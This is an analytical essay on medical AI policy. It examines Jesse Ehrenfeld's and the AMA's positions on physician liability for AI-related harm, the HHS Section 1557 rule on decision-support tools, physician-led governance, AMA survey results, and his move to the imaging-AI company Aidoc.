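It also points to the physician if the tool warned her that the patient was already taking a drug that raises the risk of bleeding, and she dismissed the warning. But if the software shows her dozens of pointless warnings a day, she will probably dismiss an important one sooner or later, and whoever designed or configured the alerts should share the blame. Ehrenfeld and DiGiorgio had the same worry, and wrote that AI must not turn into more pop-up warnings that question a physician's decisions.

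The principle is good, but it calls for an investigation of each case and does not justify shifting liability away from physicians in general. According to the American Psychiatric Association's summary, Ehrenfeld encouraged "shared responsibility" for harm, which better suits cases where fault is mixed. Investigators also need evidence about how the developer trained the tool and who tested it. This supports the demand for transparency in the column, because a physician who cannot get this information will struggle to show that the fault lay elsewhere.

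### "Solely liable" and the federal rule

In the 2023 interview, Ehrenfeld said that a current federal proposal would hold physicians "solely liable" for harm from an algorithm they had relied on, and that this would "kill the market". He did not name the proposal. AAPM, an association of medical physicists, covered similar remarks in *AMA President Criticizes Federal Efforts to Hold Doctors Liable for AI Shortfalls*, which concluded that he was probably referring to the nondiscrimination rule HHS had proposed in August 2022. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money.

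If this was the proposal he meant, he overstated it. It dealt with discrimination, so a patient harmed by a bad drug recommendation would have had a case under it only if the harm involved discrimination. HHS also wrote that providers were "not liable for clinical algorithms that they did not develop", though they could be liable for decisions they made by relying on them.

He still had grounds for concern. According to AAPM, HHS said that providers remained responsible for avoiding discriminatory decisions even if they had not designed a tool and did not know how it worked. Many developers receive no federal money, so Section 1557 does not cover them. The provider could well be the only party penalized in a case under that law, which is probably the most charitable reading of "solely". Developers could still be sued under other laws, such as those on defective products.

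HHS changed the provision, section 92.210, before finalising it in 2024:

| | Proposal, 2022 | Final rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No discrimination through the use of clinical algorithms | The same ban, with the broader term "patient care decision support tools" |
| Specific duties | None in the provision itself | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them |
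| Tools made by others | No liability for the algorithm, but possible liability for decisions that rely on it | Provider's liability does not depend on the developer's |

HHS declined to impose strict liability, which would have made providers liable for harm however careful they had been. To judge whether a provider had made reasonable efforts to identify such tools, HHS would consider, among other things, the provider's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital would have to do more than a small practice. A clinic still using the old kidney equation could comply by switching to the new one. HHS rejected requests to make developers share liability and to create a safe harbor for providers who used a tool as intended.

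In the column, Ehrenfeld described the final rule more accurately than he had described the proposal. He called it "significantly more permissive" but still objected that it gave physicians new duties and exposed them to penalties. Both points are fair. He did not mention that the rule exempts scheduling, supply chain and billing tools unrelated to clinical decisions, which include some of the uses he most wanted physicians to adopt first. He also did not mention that the rule covers insurers' tools for prior authorization. HHS cited the investigation of Cigna that had alarmed the AMA's delegates. The provision he called "problematic" could therefore help patients whose insurers use biased software to deny care.

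He also complained in the column that these tools lacked transparency requirements. Section 92.210 has none, because HHS decided that notifying patients would cost too much and noted that developers might not share their training data even with the hospitals. But HHS had already finalised a separate disclosure rule, which Ehrenfeld had supported as a proposal. From January 2025, that rule required certified health record software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its known limits, training data and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

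On 26 October 2026 HHS finalised a rule that dropped that duty, as part of an effort to make certification easier (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). In 2024 HHS had expected the disclosures to work "in tandem" with section 92.210, because they would show a hospital whether a tool used race or another protected trait. Hospitals still have a duty to find this out but are losing a main source of the information, which makes Ehrenfeld's complaint more accurate now than when he made it.

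Section 92.210 remains in force. Its duties to identify tools and reduce risk have applied since 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's list of those parts in the Federal Register (2026) does not include section 92.210. In June 2026 HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability.

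Another change may weaken the rule in practice. HHS has stopped using "disparate impact" to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even when nobody intends it to. Biased software usually harms people this way, since few developers set out to discriminate. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could make cases about algorithms harder to win, although its effect on section 92.210 is not yet clear.

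### Should physicians carry some of the liability?

Ehrenfeld's rule that a person must be able to step in protects patients only if that person checks what the software recommends. Physicians already have reasons to check, including concern for their patients, but liability gives them another when they are busy and the recommendation looks plausible. In 2022, HHS warned providers not to let an algorithm replace their own judgement.

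One commenter on the HHS proposal suggested a sensible compromise in which physicians would be liable only when a reasonable physician knew, or should have known, that a tool was likely to discriminate. The same test could apply to other kinds of harm. It would give physicians a reason to watch for faults without punishing them for those they had no way of seeing.

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two colleagues described a difficulty with this in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Myers explained that physicians risk both following the AI when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right. They often can't tell which they are doing, because the software does not show how it reached its answer. Myers and his colleagues called the burden "almost superhuman" and warned that it could increase burnout and errors. They also cited research in which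 people consistently saw physicians as more liable for harm involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators. This supports Ehrenfeld's fear that physicians would be "on the hook", though it is evidence of people's opinions rather than of how courts decide.

Their article is a viewpoint, and its warning about burnout is a prediction. Shefali Patil, a co-author, went further in McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), saying that physicians must "flawlessly interpret" AI. The law rarely requires flawlessness, and section 92.210 requires reasonable efforts. Two months after the viewpoint appeared, Ehrenfeld still listed liability and encoded bias as open questions in *Prioritizing humanity in our AI future* (2025).

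An example shows why the second risk matters. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a physician working alone is right in 80. If she always follows the tool, 10 patients get the wrong answer, and if she always ignores it, 20 do. A law that punished her only for following bad advice would push her towards ignoring the tool, and more patients would suffer. To do better than the tool, she has to catch some of its 10 mistakes without rejecting as many of its 90 correct answers.

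Holding a physician liable cannot teach her to do that. Myers and his colleagues want hospitals to give physicians checklists for evaluating AI output, track what happens to patients when physicians follow or override it, and let physicians practise in simulations. Tracking outcomes seems the most valuable, because it could show a physician where the tool tends to fail. It would also give a court a fairer basis for deciding whether she should have known better.

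## Physician-led governance, and his move to an AI company

Ehrenfeld wanted physicians to take a leading part in designing, choosing and overseeing medical AI. The AMA turned this idea, physician-led governance, into a set of principles. It released them on 28 November 2023, two weeks after its board approved them, according to Citeline's *AMA Establishes Principles For ‘Augmented Intelligence’*. The association's Council on Legislation developed the text, and Ehrenfeld, as president, presented it to the public. In the announcement he said that AI's power came with risks that demanded "a proactive and principled approach" to oversight, and that the principles would guide the AMA's talks with the administration, Congress and industry.

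### What the principles ask of a hospital

The following spring, the board proposed a policy that built on the principles, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024). Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the proposal, the developer would first disclose what the software is for, whose data it was trained on, how it performed at similar hospitals and how the developer monitors it for declining accuracy. The hospital would examine the software more closely than a scheduling tool, because a missed case of sepsis can kill. It would also decide in advance when a person reviews the output. The greater the possible harm, the earlier the review should come. A hospital that could not manage the risks should not use the tool.

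A hospital should have rules for generative AI, which can draft visit notes and messages to patients, before anyone uses it. These rules would, for instance, deal with false answers and bias and forbid staff to type confidential information into a chatbot. The AMA called for national rules and wrote that voluntary compliance "is not sufficient".

Most of these demands would protect patients no matter who did the reviewing. They are harder for a small practice, which may have nobody able to judge a developer's validation data. The AMA advised physicians to think carefully about whether to use a product if its supplier would not disclose such information.

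AMA delegates postponed the proposal in June 2024 and adopted a revised version that November. In response to the complaint that hospitals would have to disclose every algorithm, the board limited "disclosure" in the final text to AI that directly affects medical decisions at the point of care.

More importantly, the final policy replaced the spring draft's requirement for "human intervention points" with a requirement for review by a "qualified human". It defines this as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI.

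That definition leaves out nurse practitioners, who in many states can diagnose and prescribe without a physician's supervision. It may also leave out family doctors who use software to screen for diabetic retinopathy, since they often can't read the retinal photographs themselves. The AMA allowed "few exceptions" to having a human in the loop, so it might tolerate that use. But in his exit interview Ehrenfeld had asked only that a person be able to intervene.

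### Judgment where data are thin

Ehrenfeld began his column of 28 May 2025 with the shortage of physicians, which he said kept him up at night. He wrote that the country could not train enough of them over the next decade, and that AI could help by detecting disease earlier and taking over routine tasks. But he argued that a model cannot predict well from scarce data, so human judgment is needed where data are lacking. He also feared that patients would come to see physicians as "interpreters of algorithmic outputs" instead of experts who make decisions.

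Ehrenfeld's argument about scarce data is stronger for drug dosing than for rare diseases. A physician who knows how a drug works can sometimes tell that a recommended dose is wrong, even for a kind of patient on whom the tool has little data. With a rare disease, the physician is short of data too, because she may never have seen a case. Microsoft's system did far better than generalist physicians on unusual journal cases, where physicians should have the advantage if Ehrenfeld's argument is right.

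A physician may also have no way of knowing that the data are limited, because the software can present its prediction for an unusual patient just as it does for any other. The AMA's disclosure rules would help by requiring developers to describe the patients a tool is meant for and the data behind it.

The AMA's own policy expects physicians to use their judgment to "interpret or act on" an AI recommendation. Becoming interpreters would not demean physicians, since radiologists have interpreted the output of scanners for decades and patients still regard them as experts. The real danger is that physicians lose the ability to tell when the output is wrong. Ehrenfeld had told Fierce Healthcare that he was not concerned about lost skills, but in the column he listed the erosion of clinical decision-making among the open questions.

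### What the surveys found

Ehrenfeld used the AMA's latest survey to show that physicians were warming to AI. He correctly reported that 68 percent saw an advantage in it, up from 65 percent. He also wrote that AI use cases, the tasks physicians use it for, had nearly doubled "from 2024 to 2025", but the AMA had compared August 2023 with November 2024. He probably took the phrase "nearly doubled" from the AMA's survey report (AMA, 2025), which gave the correct years.

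The AMA's figure of 66 percent for physicians using AI in 2024 turned out to be too high. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), it splits into 48 percent who used AI for at least one task and 18 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The newest survey, of 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, found a large increase in use:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
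|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one task in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI tools their practice offers | Not separated | 18% | 9% |
| No AI use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The AMA's headline figure for 2026 is 81 percent, which again counts unsure respondents as users. The figure without them, 72 percent, is a better measure of use. The AMA had also lengthened its list of tasks from 15 to 17, which may explain a little of the rise.

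Physicians mostly used AI for reading and writing. Thirty-nine percent used it to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 28 percent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17 percent used it to assist with diagnosis. Many worried more than Ehrenfeld had about the loss of skills. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned that students and residents would lose skills, but only 28 percent were that concerned about losing their own.

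### Whose interests does physician control serve?

Clinicians notice mistakes that a developer might not. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (MedPage Today, 2026) reports that at the AMA's June 2026 meeting, Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, passed on another delegate's story about an AI program that misread a laboratory result. The program mistook the patient's hemoglobin, 11.2, for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. An HbA1c of 11.2 percent means badly controlled diabetes, while a hemoglobin of 11.2 is at worst mild anemia. Physicians also answer to patients more directly than a software company does, since they have to face them and can lose their licences.

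The story is secondhand, though, and it supports review by someone with clinical training, not necessarily a physician. A nurse or a pharmacist would know the difference between the two tests. The AMA seems to accept this elsewhere in its 2024 policy, which says patients may ask for a "licensed clinician" to review an AI-assisted decision.

The distinction matters because the AMA has an interest in keeping work for its members. The recovery plan that Ehrenfeld promoted as president included limits on what nonphysicians may do, and the same concern appeared in the AMA's AI policy. In November 2023, delegates considered a resolution about people who ask chatbots for information on "scope of practice", the legal limits on what each profession may do. The sponsors worried that the answers could influence patients and policymakers. The board addressed the resolution in the same report that contained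 its rules on AI.

The 2026 debate mixed the two kinds of concern. Leif Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows, raised a serious point about fairness when she warned that poor communities might get "algorithmic care" while others still saw a physician. She also told the meeting, "We have all made huge sacrifices to become a physician," which explains why physicians would want protection but not why patients should grant it.

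In the 2026 survey, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. On average, they ranked clear liability rules first and rules on telling patients about AI last. They were ranking what would persuade them, not what patients deserve, and the AMA does ask for disclosure to patients. Even so, the ranking is a good reason not to let physicians write the rules alone.

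Having an interest does not make the AMA wrong, and a body that cared only about its members' freedom would probably not ask for binding national regulation. In November 2025 the AMA told a Senate committee that physicians should be "full partners" from design to deployment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. That wording leaves room for nurses and patients to be partners too. The AMA's 2024 policy is less inclusive. It calls for medical specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticians to set the standards for AI in their fields, while patients mostly have a right to information.

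The shortage of physicians is the hardest problem for this position. If there will never be enough physicians, requiring one to be involved in every clinical decision limits how much AI can help. Utah has been testing one alternative, a pilot program for AI-based prescription renewals. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, objected that renewing drugs such as blood thinners is not merely administrative work. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the pilot in a newspaper op-ed, writing that patients must be able to trust that such technology is safe, effective and under meaningful oversight (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

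These are good reasons to test the program carefully and start with low-risk drugs. They don't settle whether software should be allowed to renew, say, a stable patient's blood pressure pills if it proves as safe as physicians at doing so. The AMA's principle that oversight should be proportionate to risk would favour allowing it, but its definition of a qualified human would not. The principle is the better guide because it depends on what happens to patients rather than who holds a licence.

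### Chief medical officer of Aidoc

On 7 January 2026, a little over seven months after the column, Aidoc announced that Ehrenfeld had become its chief medical officer. The company sells AI that analyses medical scans and feeds the results into hospitals' work, and it says it has more than 1,600 hospitals as customers. *He went from AMA to a loaded AI startup* (Aguilar, 2026), a newsletter from the health news site STAT, reported that Aidoc has raised about $350 million. Stempniak's *Radiology vendor Aidoc hires former AMA president as chief medical officer* reported that Ehrenfeld also remained a part-time professor at the Medical College of Wisconsin. Aidoc described him as "fresh from the national stage", though his presidency had ended a year and a half earlier.

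Ehrenfeld said that Aidoc had succeeded by building technology physicians trust, and that he wanted to extend its impact. He told STAT, "The system is going to implode if we do not reengineer it," which is consistent with the concern about staffing in the column. On the day of the announcement, he was due to speak at CES on "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal. CES's *Jesse Ehrenfeld* lists agents that make clinical decisions among the panel's subjects.

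At the AMA, Ehrenfeld argued that liability should fall on whoever could best prevent the harm, which often means the developer. He now works for a developer, and his remarks in Aidoc's announcement do not mention liability. A company executive can still make that argument. Robeznieks reported that Michael Abramoff, who developed the retinopathy device IDx-DR, told an AMA audience that a company whose AI does a specialist's job must "assume liability". If Ehrenfeld said the same about Aidoc's products, it would be strong evidence that he still holds his earlier view.

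The AMA's firmest demand on liability may not apply to Aidoc. It covers developers of autonomous AI, and one of Aidoc's newest projects would probably keep a physician involved. The project, a feature still in development, would analyse chest X-rays and draft preliminary reports on more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. The FDA has given it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but does not permit Aidoc to sell it.

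A radiologist who checks and signs each report would satisfy the AMA's rule that a physician must give final review to anything AI writes on her behalf. She would also be close to the role Ehrenfeld warned about, since she might see the software's draft before forming her own view. If she and the software both miss a tumour, her signature is on the report, so keeping a physician in the loop can suit the vendor as well as the profession.

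Hospitals also have to find out whether a tool stays accurate, because a model can get worse as patients, scanners and treatments change, a problem known as drift. Before he joined Aidoc, Ehrenfeld told Scientific American that "we have no standards" for evaluating and monitoring algorithms in use. The magazine described a Yale study that found huge differences among six systems for predicting which patients would deteriorate. Running the data took a supercomputer several days, so few hospitals could repeat the study, and many will depend on what the vendor tells them. STAT's newsletter lists drift and the FDA's updated AI guidance among the subjects of his January interview, but doesn't quote him on either.

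Ehrenfeld's new job at Aidoc creates a conflict of interest whenever he recommends clinical AI in public, because his employer sells it. The job is a much weaker reason to criticize his record at the AMA, where he asked for more disclosure and more liability for developers, both of which would cost a company like Aidoc money.

The kinder reading is that he followed his own advice by joining the company as a physician who can influence products before hospitals buy them. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, said Ehrenfeld would keep its strategy "grounded in safety, quality and real-world physician experience". But according to the company's description of the job, he is to support health systems as they move from single tools to "a comprehensive clinical AI strategy", which is what Aidoc sells. That sounds more like helping customers adopt the product than designing it. Better evidence of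 physician input would be a product that Aidoc changed or delayed because he objected, or accuracy figures that it published for each hospital over time.

### The AMA's stricter line in 2026

In June 2026, delegates told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI that performs clinical work. The laws would require such tools to fit into a physician-led team, operate "at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable data on safety and efficacy, Henry reported. The American Academy of Family Physicians had preferred to study the matter further. Delegates did order a study of whether and how states might license such systems, though the AMA's headline was *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In October the AMA followed with a governance framework for agentic AI, according to Gleeson's *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic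 AI solutions* (2026).

The delegates also addressed insurers' use of AI. The AMA now opposes autonomous AI replacing a physician's review of coverage decisions. It wants insurers' tools audited every year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. The audits are a useful addition to the June 2023 policy because a tool that was fair when an insurer bought it may become unfair.

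Most of this is consistent with Ehrenfeld's own positions. The first of his four questions was whether there was evidence that a tool works, and he had wanted humans to review insurers' denials. But the AMA now wants more physician control over autonomous AI than he did. Its older policy accepted that autonomous AI could diagnose patients. Ehrenfeld asked for a person who could step in, the House of Delegates specified that this person must be a physician, and the AMA now wants the treating physician to direct the tool from the start. In 2023 he praised retinopathy screening that could take place in a pharmacy. Under the rule the AMA now wants, a pharmacy could not offer that screening to a walk-in customer unless a treating physician was directing its use.
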